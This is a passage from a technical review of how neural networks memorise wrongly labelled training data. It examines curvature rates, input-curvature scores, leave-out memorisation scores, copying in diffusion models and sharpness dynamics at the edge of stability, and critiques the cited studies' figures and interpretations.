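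Poschl didn't track the rate over epochs on correctly labelled data, so we can't tell whether the wrong labels caused the rise. Poschl also didn't record how many wrong labels the networks had memorised at each epoch. The nearest independent evidence comes from Kumar and Amid (2021), in *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise*. They trained a small tanh network on 1,000 Two Moons points, also with 30% of the labels flipped. The decision boundary still followed the crescents at epoch 6, but by epoch 20 it had bent to fit wrong labels. Memorisation during Poschl's plateau is therefore plausible, although epochs in the two set-ups aren't directly comparable.

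A simpler process, a steepening of the margin, could also raise the rate. Suppose the margin z rises linearly as the input crosses the boundary. If training doubles its slope, the loss keeps its shape but is squeezed into half the width, and the rate goes up by 0.69. Steepening by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 would produce the whole late rise without moving the boundary or adding wiggles to it. Networks trained on correct labels also grow steeper at the boundary, because cross-entropy rewards confidence on points they already classify correctly.

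*KANs need curvature* (Bagrow, 2026) makes a related distinction between how steep a network's output is and how much it bends. Poschl's penalty acts on the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which combines the two. For squared error at a perfect fit only the steepness remains, while for cross-entropy at the decision boundary both contribute.

One of Poschl's results counts against the steepness explanation. Rates computed from the network's raw output, which don't change when the output is multiplied by a constant, correlated at 0.966 with rates computed from the loss. But that comparison was between trained networks. Plotting the raw-output rate over the 50 epochs would show whether steepness explains the late rise.

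Even if memorisation explains the rise, someone with only unlabelled inputs could not pick out epoch 15 on the rising curve. The rate was already climbing while the networks were learning the true pattern, and Poschl identifies the late part of the climb by when test error levels off.

### A plateau that can hide a doubling of the error

A test error of 31% is surprisingly high for Two Moons, since forty networks that Poschl trained on correct labels averaged 3.42%. The likely reason is that the test labels had the same 30% noise as the training labels, though Poschl doesn't say whether they did.

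If the test labels were also noisy, Toner and Storkey's formula gives a measured error of 0.3 + 0.4e for a true error e. A network with a true error of 3.42% would then have a measured error of 31.4%, almost exactly the final test error of the networks trained on noisy labels. If the test labels were clean, flipping 30% of the training labels would have to have made the networks nine times worse on an easy task, and they would have to have stayed that bad from epoch 15 on.

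| Network | Measured test error | True error if 30% of test labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 36% | 15% |
| Without penalty, caption | 31.0% | 2.5% |
| With penalty, caption | 31.4% | 3.5% |
| Without penalty, main text | 31.89% | 4.7% |
| With penalty, main text | 32.44% | 6.1% |

With 30% of the test labels wrong, a measured error of 31% corresponds to a true error of 2.5%, and 32% corresponds to 5%. If the measured error rose from 31% to 32% over 35 epochs, the network would be making twice as many mistakes, but the curve would look flat next to the earlier fall from 36%. A measured error of 31%, rounded to the nearest point, could correspond to a true error anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.8%. The plateau on which Poschl's claim depends could therefore be the start of ordinary overfitting. The MNIST networks of Baygorrea and Gomes, scored against correct labels, showed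 no such plateau.

The true errors in the table are rough estimates. In a test set of 1,000 points, the share of flipped labels would typically differ from 30% by about 1.4 points, which shifts the inferred true error by 3.6 points. Comparisons between networks tested on the same points are more reliable.

Those comparisons don't favour the penalty. Poschl describes the final errors with and without it as comparable, but the true error would be 1.0 to 1.4 points higher with the penalty, which is about a third more mistakes. Poschl also tried six penalty strengths with 40 networks at each. The strongest penalty reduced the rate from 1.59 to 0.94, but measured error rose from 32.25% to 32.47%, which would mean a rise in true error from 5.6% to 6.2%. These increases in error are small, but removing the extra curvature didn't make the networks more accurate in either experiment.

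### Finished networks: more noise, lower rate

On Two Moons, networks trained on noisier data finished with lower rates, the opposite of what we would expect if wrong labels drive the rate up. The 40 networks trained on correct labels averaged 1.98 (95% interval 1.71 to 2.27), while most of the groups trained with 30% noise averaged about 1.6. The late values of 1.85 and 2.24 in the training-curve experiment fall inside the interval for correct labels. No fixed threshold on the rate could separate networks trained with label noise from those trained without it.

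Among the networks trained on correct labels, the rate was not reliably related to test error (r = −0.165, p = 0.31). Poschl then pooled 120 observations across noise conditions and fitted a line with a reported slope of −0.285 (95% interval −0.320 to −0.256). Poschl interprets this as 0.29 percentage points more error for each unit of curvature rate, but a negative slope means less error.

The units also look wrong. If the regression used errors as fractions, a slope of −0.285 means 28.5 percentage points less error per unit of the rate. That fits the data much better, since the noisy group had a rate of 1.59 and an error of 32%, and the clean group 1.98 and 3%. On this reading, the line mostly reflects the difference between the two groups, with label noise raising the error and lowering the rate.

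The same pattern was much stronger on MNIST. Poschl trained small convolutional networks and fitted derivatives 2 to 4 at held-out images. The rate was about −3.0 with correct labels, −3.9 with 20% noise and −4.5 with 40%. Its correlation with test error was −0.91, so networks with higher error tended to have lower rates. Poschl concludes that overly flat networks were underfitting, or learning too little from the training set. Training accuracy would show whether they were, since a network that has memorised its wrong labels fits the training set well.

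The number of input dimensions may be enough to explain the difference in sign between the two datasets, which Poschl takes as evidence that each task has its own natural curvature. A random direction among MNIST's 784 pixels typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one direction that matters to the network. Each further derivative brings in another factor of 1/28, which lowers the rate by 3.3. If Poschl used random directions on MNIST as on Two Moons, this effect would account for most of the gap between 1.6 and −3.

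The steady rise may also be only part of a longer curve. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, 2022) measured how sharply the loss changes as inputs move around the training points. This sharpness rose and fell over epochs, with higher peaks around wrongly labelled points. Large networks that had fitted all their labels ended up with a smooth loss around the training points. Fifty epochs may have been too few for the small networks here to reach a fall.

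### What harm the extra curvature might do

The penalty experiment doesn't support the obvious candidate, higher test error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show theoretically why extra nonlinearity need not hurt. They analysed kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function. In large problems, this function splits into a linear part, which learns the shared rule, and a higher-order part, which lets the model fit unpredictable labels. On new inputs, the higher-order part acts like a penalty on the linear part. When the higher-order part is weak, test error reaches a minimum and then rises. At a critical strength, the lowest test error of all comes at the end of training, after the model has fitted every random label.

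Poschl proposes poor calibration as a second kind of harm. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8, and the expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On MNIST with correct labels, stronger penalties reduced this error from 0.012 to 0.008 while accuracy stayed near 97.8%.

The results are harder to interpret when 20% of the MNIST training labels are wrong. Poschl varied which derivatives the penalty covered and used three networks for each setting.

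| Derivatives penalised | Penalty scale | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Curvature rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 4th | 100 | 94.5% | 0.080 | −2.74 |
| 2nd to 4th | 200 | 95.3% | 0.080 | −2.76 |
| 2nd only | 200 | 95.4% | 0.094 | −3.05 |
| 1st to 4th | 100 | 96.4% | 0.169 | −4.13 |
| 1st to 4th | 200 | 96.1% | 0.213 | −4.62 |
| 1st only | 200 | 89.4% | 0.429 | −5.49 |

Poschl recommends keeping the rate between about −2.7 and −3.1, where calibration is best, but the most accurate networks had a rate of −4.13. Their poor calibration is also what you would expect from a network that doesn't memorise wrong labels. The test labels must have been correct, because these accuracies are far above 80%. At this noise rate, a network that learns the digits and memorises nothing gives the true digit a probability of about 0.8 but is correct on about 97% of properly labelled images, a gap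 of 0.17. Networks with a gap of 0.08 were more confident than that, which suggests some memorisation. The table has no row for networks without a penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty reduced memorisation.

Poschl's comparison with sharpness-aware minimisation uses only correct labels. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced this method, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then updates them with the gradient found there. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. On MNIST both methods reached 99.3% accuracy. Penalising derivatives 1 to 4 gave a calibration error of 0.0029, compared with 0.0040 for sharpness-aware minimisation, but training took 646 seconds instead of 235.

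Sharpness-aware minimisation gains most when labels are noisy. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) reports a best test accuracy 17% higher than with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 30% noise. It attributes the gain mainly to what happens during training, when correctly labelled examples keep a large share of the gradient even after the network has fitted them, rather than to a flatter final solution. A comparison on wrong labels would have been a much harder test for Poschl's penalty.

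The best-supported harm of memorising wrong labels is vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in the input. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, define adversarial error as the share of inputs for which some point within a given distance makes the classifier wrong. Memorising a wrong label creates such a point for every input within that distance of it. They prove that if the data form tight clusters, each containing a single class, then even with a modest training set, any classifier that fits all the noisy labels is vulnerable.

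For example, suppose the data form ten clusters, each holding a tenth of the data, and 1% of the labels are flipped. With about 5,300 training examples, the probability is at least 95% that every cluster contains a wrongly labelled one. A shift no longer than a cluster's diameter can then make the network misclassify any new input, even if ordinary test error is close to zero.

Sanyal and colleagues saw this in an experiment with two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, flipped some of the labels, and trained a network until it fitted them all. Test error stayed near zero over a range of noise rates, while adversarial error jumped. Most successful attacks moved an input close to a memorised wrong label. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation,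 and label noise* (2022) extends the theorem to every input distribution of bounded extent, given enough data, and finds that mistakes by human labellers do less damage than uniform noise at the same rate.

This kind of harm would fit a rising curvature rate with a flat test error, since small islands around wrong labels need steep, rapidly changing outputs. Poschl didn't attack the Two Moons networks. One could check for this harm with little compute by counting the test points within a short distance of a wrong prediction at epochs 15 and 50, with and without the penalty.

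## CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: curvature around training images rises, then falls

Two years before the Two Moons experiment, Garg and colleagues tracked input curvature on photographs and found a different pattern. The average curvature around the training images rose for about 20 epochs and then fell, while the average around images the network had not trained on kept rising.

### Estimating the curvature around one image

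The input curvature score of a training image x is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels, and this sum equals the trace of H². A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so H has more than nine million entries, and computing it for every image at every epoch would be far too slow. Garg and colleagues estimate the score like this:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry per pixel value, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
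2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image twice, at x and at x + hv, with h = 0.001.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The difference is approximately h × Hv.
4. Square its length, and average over ten random vectors.
5. Repeat at every epoch of training, and average over the epochs.

This works because the squared length of Hv is vᵀH²v, and on average the random signs in v cancel the off-diagonal terms of H². For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the score should be 9 + 1 = 10. With v = (1, 1), Hv is (3, 3) and its squared length is 18. With v = (1, −1), the squared length is 2, so the average is 10. The trace of H is only 2, because the negative eigenvalue cancels part of the positive one.

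The constant h drops out because only the ranking of images matters. The paper's pseudocode sums the lengths of the differences instead of the squared lengths, which could change the ranking slightly.

Training with the score took about ten times as long per batch as training without it (1.0 seconds against 0.1) and used more than three times as much memory. The score requires the training images and their given labels but no held-out data.

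As with the curvature rate, the label has little direct effect on the score, because the networks were mostly ResNet18, whose outputs are piecewise linear in the input. A wrong label therefore raises the score mainly through the changes training makes to the network to fit that label. The label can still have some direct effect, because the step from x to x + hv can cross from one linear piece to another.

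### Leave-out memorisation scores

To check that high curvature marks memorised images, Garg and colleagues needed a measure of memorisation that didn't come from watching training. They used the leave-out score, which goes back to Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). An example's score is the probability that a network trained on the whole dataset predicts the example's label, minus the probability that a network trained without that example does. If the probabilities are 1 and 0.1, the score is 0.9, and the network rarely predicts the label unless it was trained on the example.

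Computing these scores directly would take millions of training runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each network counts as "trained with" for the images it saw and "trained without" for the rest. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, so each image was in the training set of about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200. Their error bound implies a typical error per score of at most about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and about 0.05 for ImageNet, where they trained 2,000 networks.

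The leave-out score can also be high for correctly labelled images. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more, and they were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and unusual but correct examples. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. A signal that tracked these scores perfectly would still flag many images that help the network.

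### How well the two scores agree

Garg and colleagues compared the curvature scores from one training run with the leave-out scores, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. With weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, the similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Without weight decay, it was 0.73 and 0.66.

They argue that these cosine similarities are high for lists of 50,000 and about 1.27 million numbers. But the lists contain almost only positive numbers, which raises the cosine similarity expected by chance at any length. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Curvature scores are much more skewed, which lowers the chance level, but the paper doesn't report it.

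The comparisons with other scores are more convincing. On CIFAR-100, the epoch at which the network learns an image reached 0.61, the distance to the nearest successful attack 0.57, and the time the network takes to forget the image 0.51. Curvature scores from four network designs had similarities between 0.74 and 0.82.

Averaging curvature over epochs was essential. Curvature measured only at the end of training had a similarity to the leave-out scores of just 0.18 when the network was trained with weight decay and 0.12 without it. Until overfitting began, curvature at a single epoch matched the scores about as well as the running average did. After that the match got worse, and did so faster without weight decay.

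### Planted wrong labels and conflicting duplicates

In a second test, Garg and colleagues added symmetric label noise at rates from 1% to 10% and trained a ResNet18 on the noisy data. The table gives the chance that a wrongly labelled image scores higher than a correctly labelled one. Confident learning flags labels that disagree with cross-validated predictions. Forgetting time is how long the network keeps predicting an image's given label once training continues without that image. Low confidence is one minus the network's confidence.

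| Dataset and noise rate | Input curvature | Forgetting time | Confident learning | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, 10% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 97.4% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 92.9% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 90.9% | 94.8% | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 84.3% | 91.0% | 84.6% | 83.4% |

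Curvature did best on MNIST and at 1% noise on CIFAR-10. At 10% noise, confident learning was slightly ahead of it on both CIFAR datasets, although the paper says curvature beats confident learning at every noise rate on every dataset. Combining curvature with forgetting time gave the best results on both CIFAR datasets, 94.8% and 91.9% at 10% noise.

When wrong labels are rare, a method can score a high percentage and still flag mostly correct labels. On CIFAR-100 with 1% noise, 500 of the 50,000 images have wrong labels. At 90.9%, about 4,500 correctly labelled images rank above the average wrongly labelled one. These tests stop at 10% noise. At the higher rates that Baygorrea and Gomes used on MNIST, the ordinary loss picked out wrong labels almost perfectly, and recording it takes no extra computation.

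The scores also exposed errors already in the datasets. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, such as one photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". On ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 did. The leave-out scores released by Feldman and Zhang had not identified these pairs. When Garg and colleagues planted 250 duplicates in CIFAR-100, 80 of the 100 highest-curvature images were planted duplicates.

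Identical images with different labels rank highest in curvature because the curvature of the loss contains the factor p(1 − p). A network has to give both copies the same prediction, so the best it can do is give each label a probability p of one half. The factor is then at its maximum, 0.25, and further training can't reduce it. The leave-out score of such an image can't get close to 1, because a network trained on both copies gives the image each label only about half the time.

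### The curve during training

Garg and colleagues then examined curvature separately at each epoch for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. Average curvature on the training images rose until about epoch 20, when the validation loss began to rise, and then fell. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet. On both datasets, the images with the highest leave-out scores had above-average curvature at every epoch.

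The curvature peak looks like a warning sign that can be found without held-out images or labels. It came two epochs after the lowest validation loss. The researchers tested it as a stopping rule and also ran an attack that tries to tell whether a given image was in the training set, where guessing scores 50%.

| Epoch | What happens there | Test accuracy | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
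| 17 | Lowest validation loss | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| 19 | Highest training curvature | 59.3% | 56.6% |
| 200 | End of training | 67.0% | 82.6% |

Stopping at the peak would have left test accuracy 7.7 points lower. The validation loss was rising because the network was becoming more confident in its mistakes, even though it was making fewer of them. If overfitting means that the test error rises, this network hadn't started to overfit at epoch 19. Much of the later gain may come from cuts in the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Garg and colleagues cut it tenfold at epoch 150 in their CIFAR runs, long after a rule that stops at epoch 19 would have ended training.

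The attack results show that the peak marks a change in how the network responds to training images. Until about epoch 19 it responds to them much as it does to new images, and afterwards it responds differently. This change matters for privacy, but the peak does not work as an alarm for wrong labels, because curvature rose and fell in an ordinary run with no deliberately added label noise.

### Growing margins produce the fall

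Garg and colleagues attribute the fall to growing margins. While the network is still getting images onto the correct side of the decision boundary, small changes in the pixels change the loss a lot. After that, cross-entropy keeps enlarging the margins, which shrinks the factor p(1 − p) towards zero.

They illustrate this with a toy problem of two spirals in the plane. They trained a network with seven fully connected layers on 15 points per class, 30% of them corrupted. The decision boundary changed shape visibly between epochs 20, 30 and 50. Later the boundary hardly changed, but the outputs kept moving further apart and the curvature dropped.

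In the two-class case, if the margin z is linear in the pixels, the only nonzero eigenvalue of H is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the gradient of z, and the score is the square of that eigenvalue. Suppose that training only multiplies the network's outputs by a constant, which leaves memorisation unchanged. The table shows the resulting score relative to its starting value for an image whose margin starts at 1 and for one whose margin starts at 0.1, very near the boundary.

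| Outputs multiplied by | Score, margin starts at 1 | Score, margin starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 78 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 555 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 6,200 |

For the image with margin 1, the score rises and then collapses, as the training curves do. For the image near the boundary, the growing steepness keeps the score rising over the whole range. A network that has fitted its training set leaves few training images near the boundary, so their average score falls. New images have margins of every size, so some always lie near the boundary, however steep the outputs become, and these dominate the average. This is enough to produce a falling training curve and a rising validation curve without any change in the network's predictions.

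Memorisation surely contributes in real runs, but the average curve can't separate the two causes. A useful check would be to rescale the outputs to a fixed average confidence at each epoch before measuring curvature.

### Why the Two Moons curve kept rising

Poschl's curve rose steadily until training stopped. One reason it would not show a fall like the one on CIFAR-100 is that Poschl measured only test points with a top probability of at most 0.65. For such points p(1 − p) lies between 0.23 and 0.25, so if Poschl selected the points afresh at each epoch, the selection kept the factor that brings the training curve down nearly constant. Garg's validation curve, also measured on images not used in training, rose throughout too.

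The other reason is that the curvature rate does not depend on the size of the curvature. For a confidently fitted point the loss is approximately e^(−z), so doubling the slope of z raises the rate by 0.69 even when the curvature is shrinking towards zero. The same steepening of the network can therefore lower Garg's score on the training images and raise Poschl's rate.

The spiral and Two Moons experiments both use two classes in the plane and 30% noise. But Garg and colleagues don't say whether they corrupted the labels of the spiral points or their positions, so the spiral experiment may not have involved label noise.

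### Theory and cheaper scores

A separate result supports the difference in curvature between training and new images. In *Curvature Clues*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy found that input curvature on ImageNet was higher on average for test images than for training images, in ResNet50 networks trained by Feldman and Zhang. They attribute this to training, which optimises the loss at the training images and so leaves them in flatter regions. They used the difference to build a privacy attack, which beat earlier attacks on CIFAR-100 once the training set had about 5,000 images. Ravikumar and Roy also worked on the original curvature score, so this isn't an independent replication.

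The theoretical link between curvature and memorisation comes from Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*. They prove that, with high probability,

leave-out score ≤ (input curvature) / L + c₁,

where L is an upper limit on the loss. The curvature is the average for networks trained without the example, so the theorem concerns curvature at an image that is new to the network. The constant c₁ is the same for every example. It contains, among other things, the term (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ limits the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new data.

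That term makes the bound uninformative in practice. The leave-out score can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if the term is below 1. With 50,000 examples, 4m − 1 is 199,999, so γ must be less than 1/200,000 of L. A CIFAR-100 classifier that fits its training set and misclassifies a quarter or more of new images has a far larger gap than that.

Ravikumar and colleagues support their theorem mainly with a plot. They used 1,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 100 trained on ImageNet, sorted the images into 50 bins by leave-out score, and plotted the average score against the highest curvature in each bin. The points lay close to a straight line except at the ends. The fit improved when they added a factor for the number of images in each bin.

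This is a limited test of the theorem because the highest value in a bin is a poor guide to a typical image there, and because the theorem uses the trace of H while the experiment measured the trace of H². Doubling every eigenvalue doubles the trace of H but quadruples the trace of H², so a straight line in one quantity would be a curve in the other. The plot does show that groups of strongly memorised images include some with very high curvature.

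The same group has since proposed scores that need less compute than input curvature. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) adds up an image's ordinary loss over all of training. This takes about 14 times less compute and finds wrong labels and duplicates at least as well as the best earlier methods. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues) adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and reports that this runs about 140 times faster than input curvature. The gradient also rises, peaks and declines during training, and the overall size of the weights follows the same timing. The paper proposes stopping training when the weights' size peaks, which needs no validation set. If that peak comes as early as the curvature peak did on CIFAR-100, stopping there would forgo the same large gain in test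 accuracy.

### Diffusion models: a turn in the validation curvature

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. It learns to do this by predicting the noise added to training images, so training involves no labels. Memorisation here means instead that the model generates copies of its training images.

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained models on small subsets of ImageNet and CelebA, a set of face photographs, and measured the trace of H² for the denoising loss on training and validation images. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted how many were copies. An image counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

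Training curvature rose throughout, even before the models produced any copies, so its rise doesn't show when copying began. Validation curvature was more informative. On CelebA it followed training curvature at first, then diverged from it when the share of copies began to grow faster. On ImageNet it fell to a minimum, then rose as copying became heavy. Validation loss kept falling throughout, so it alone gave no reason to stop training.

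Training curvature eventually fell in the classifiers but not here, which fits the margin explanation because the denoising loss is a squared error and has no factor like p(1 − p). This evidence is only suggestive, since the tasks and networks differ in many other ways.

The turning point comes late in training. Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative gap between training and validation curvature reaches a threshold or a local maximum. On ImageNet, the maximum came at around 100,000 training steps, but when copying began varied widely with the number of training images.

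| Training images | Step at which copies first appeared | Share of copies later in training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,000 | 99.8% at step 150,000 |
| 256 | 5,000 | 95.5% at step 200,000 |
| 512 | 7,000 | 85.0% at step 2,000,000 |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 19.9% at step 2,000,000 |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | never above 0.57% |
| 4,096 | 500,000 | a few copies at one checkpoint only |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and contradict its main text, which states that every model except the one trained on 4,096 images reached 100%. By the appendix figures, when the gap reached its maximum, the model trained on 128 images had been producing copies for more than 30 times as many steps as it had taken to start producing them. Sule and colleagues say that memorisation is already high at the maximum and that finding its onset needs a better statistic. They also found that the curvature around a single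 training image doesn't predict how often the model copies it.

Both signals, the split and the turn, need held-out images. Those images need no labels for a diffusion model, and the labels would hardly matter for a classifier built from piecewise linear units. A validation curvature curve could therefore help someone who has plenty of unlabelled images but few trustworthy labels. On CIFAR-100, though, that curve rose throughout training, including the long stretch when test accuracy was still improving, so it had no turn to indicate when to stop.

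## Sharpness in the weights during ordinary training

Computing sharpness requires no held-out data, but a rise in sharpness is not a reliable sign of wrong labels, because sharpness also rises in ordinary training with correct labels, sometimes several hundredfold. The step size often determines the level at which it stops rising.

### Why sharpness stops near 2/s

In full-batch gradient descent, every update uses the whole training set and moves each weight by the step size s times the slope of the loss. Suppose the loss is the parabola ½aw² in a single weight w, with curvature a. The slope is aw, and one update turns w into

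w − s × aw = (1 − sa)w.

After t updates, the distance from the minimum is |1 − sa|^t times the starting distance. It shrinks only if 1 − sa lies between −1 and 1. Since s and a are both positive, this means a must be less than 2/s. For a step size of 0.01, the limit on a is 200.

| Curvature a | Factor 1 − sa | Distance after 10 updates, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 150 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
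| 190 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 2.6 |

When the curvature is above the limit, each update overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With many weights, each principal direction of the Hessian behaves like its own one-weight problem, so the sharpest direction is the first to diverge as the step size grows. In a bowl with curvatures 20 and 1, a step size of 0.09 works because the limit is 2/0.09, or about 22. A step size of 0.11 lowers the limit to about 18, so the weights diverge along the steep direction while still converging along the shallow one.

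The curvature of a real network's loss changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by full-batch gradient descent. As long as sharpness was below 2/s, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. At a step size of 0.01 it reached 200, and the weights began to swing more and more widely along the sharpest direction, as the formula predicts. About 215 updates later, the training loss spiked. It then kept falling unevenly rather than diverging, while sharpness hovered at or just above 200. They call this regime the edge of stability, and they also found it in convolutional networks and a transformer.

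Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the weights don't fly off. A loss with two weights, w and h, shows the idea:

½hw² − rh, with r a positive constant.

The curvature along w is h, so h represents the sharpness. The slope with respect to h is ½w² − r, so each update changes h by s(r − ½w²). While w is close to zero, h rises steadily. Once h passes 2/s, the swings in w grow until w² exceeds 2r, and then h falls. When h drops below 2/s, the swings shrink and h starts to rise again.

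### Large rises with ordinary labels

Cohen and colleagues also trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on all of CIFAR-10 with its original labels, using steps so small that sharpness never reached the limit. By the time the network had fitted 99% of the training set, sharpness had risen from about 6 to a peak of 2,228. At a practical step size of 0.16, the limit is 2/0.16 = 12.5. With the same network and labels, sharpness can therefore rise 350-fold or twofold, depending on the step size.

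Step sizes small enough to stay clear of the limit are too slow for real use. This network would have needed at least 16,622 updates with such a step size, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16. Under full-batch training with a practical step size, sharpness would therefore reach its ceiling and stay there, so it couldn't show when memorisation starts.

Cutting the step size can by itself make sharpness rise late in training. In one run, Cohen and colleagues trained a network at the edge of stability with a sharpness ceiling of 200, then cut the step size after 6,000 updates, which raised the ceiling to 300. Sharpness began to rise at once and stopped near the new ceiling. People often cut the step size late in training, as Garg and colleagues did at epoch 150 on CIFAR. If the cut came during the plateau, the resulting rise could look exactly like late-stage sharpening.

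Momentum, which adds a share β of the previous update to the current one, also changes the sharpness limit. For standard momentum the limit is (2 + 2β)/s, which is 380 for β = 0.9 and a step size s of 0.01. Nesterov momentum, a common variant, divides this limit by 1 + 2β, giving about 136.

The starting weights also affect how sharpness changes. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023) trained fully connected networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss. With large starting weights, sharpness fell and then rose only slightly, and it never reached 2/s even when the loss was below 0.00001. When they scaled the network's weights and updates differently, sharpness rose from the start until it reached 2/s.

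### What sets the amount of sharpening

Cohen and colleagues found more sharpening with larger training sets, deeper networks and narrower networks. They could not say why it happens at all. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, derive much of the pattern from a very simple network that multiplies its input by one weight vector and then by a chain of single weights. They measure how hard a dataset is to fit with the quantity

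Q = sum of d²/σ² over all patterns in the data.

A pattern here is a way in which the inputs vary together across the examples, σ is the strength of that variation, and d is how much of the labels lies along it. Labels that depend on weak patterns make Q large, because the network needs large weights to pick them up. For squared error, equally sized layers and very small steps, they show that the final sharpness is close to

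σ₁² × Q^((D − 1)/D) / N,

where σ₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern, D is the depth and N is the number of examples. For pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the averages over 50 random subsets are:

| Training pictures | Q | Predicted sharpness, 2 layers | Predicted sharpness, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.4 | 5,243 | 16,391 |

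More data raises the predicted sharpness mainly through Q. Depth raises it only when Q is above 1, a reversal that Yoo and colleagues also saw in trained networks. The formula also ranked the sharpness of wider networks fairly well. Across random subsets of the data, its predictions had a correlation with the measured final sharpness of 0.99 for a five-layer linear network and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network, although the predicted and measured values didn't match.

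The effect of width is less settled. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks trained with cross-entropy, but Yoo and colleagues found that this may not hold for squared error.

Most training uses small random batches of examples instead of the full set, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Sharpness then settles below 2/s, and smaller batches leave it lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the gap with the same mechanism as in the two-weight example. Random differences between batches keep kicking the weights along the sharpest direction, so the swings never die down. Larger swings push sharpness down, and it comes to rest at a distance

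sβσ²/(4α)

below 2/s. In this formula σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the sharpest direction, α is the rate at which training would otherwise raise sharpness, and β is the strength of the restoring push (not the momentum). The variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. If batches of 256 settle at 180 under a ceiling of 200, batches of 128 should therefore settle near 160, other things being equal. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measured gaps in three kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

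### With cross-entropy, sharpness falls at the end

With cross-entropy loss, sharpness falls at the end of training because the margins grow, as happened in the airplane and automobile experiment. Cohen and colleagues saw the fall begin as training accuracy approached 100%.

Wrong labels would delay this fall. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a network that has learned the true pattern perfectly and memorised nothing has a training accuracy of 70%. It can approach 100% only by memorising nearly all the wrong labels, so sharpness should drop as memorisation finishes. This is a prediction from Cohen and colleagues' explanation, as they didn't corrupt any labels. If it is right, a detector based on a late rise in sharpness could miss memorisation altogether. One based on a fall would detect it late, and would also give a false alarm in every clean run that reaches full training accuracy.

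### Wrong labels can push sharpness either way

In the formula of Yoo and colleagues, wrong labels raise sharpness if the network fits them. Suppose there are 100 examples with labels +1 or −1. The inputs contain a strong pattern of strength 10, which matches the true labels exactly, and a weak pattern of strength 1. The label vector has length 10. If every label is correct, Q = 10²/10² = 1. If 10 labels are wrong, the label vector's component along the strong pattern drops to 8, and the remainder has length 6. If that remainder lies along the weak pattern, Q = 8²/10² + 6²/1² = 36.64. For a two-layer network, Yoo and colleagues' exact bounds then put the final sharpness at about 6.2, compared with 2 when every label is correct.

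In this example, fitting wrong labels can triple sharpness, but going from 300 to 1,000 ordinary cat and dog pictures raises the predicted sharpness fivefold, so a high value could come from either wrong labels or more pictures.

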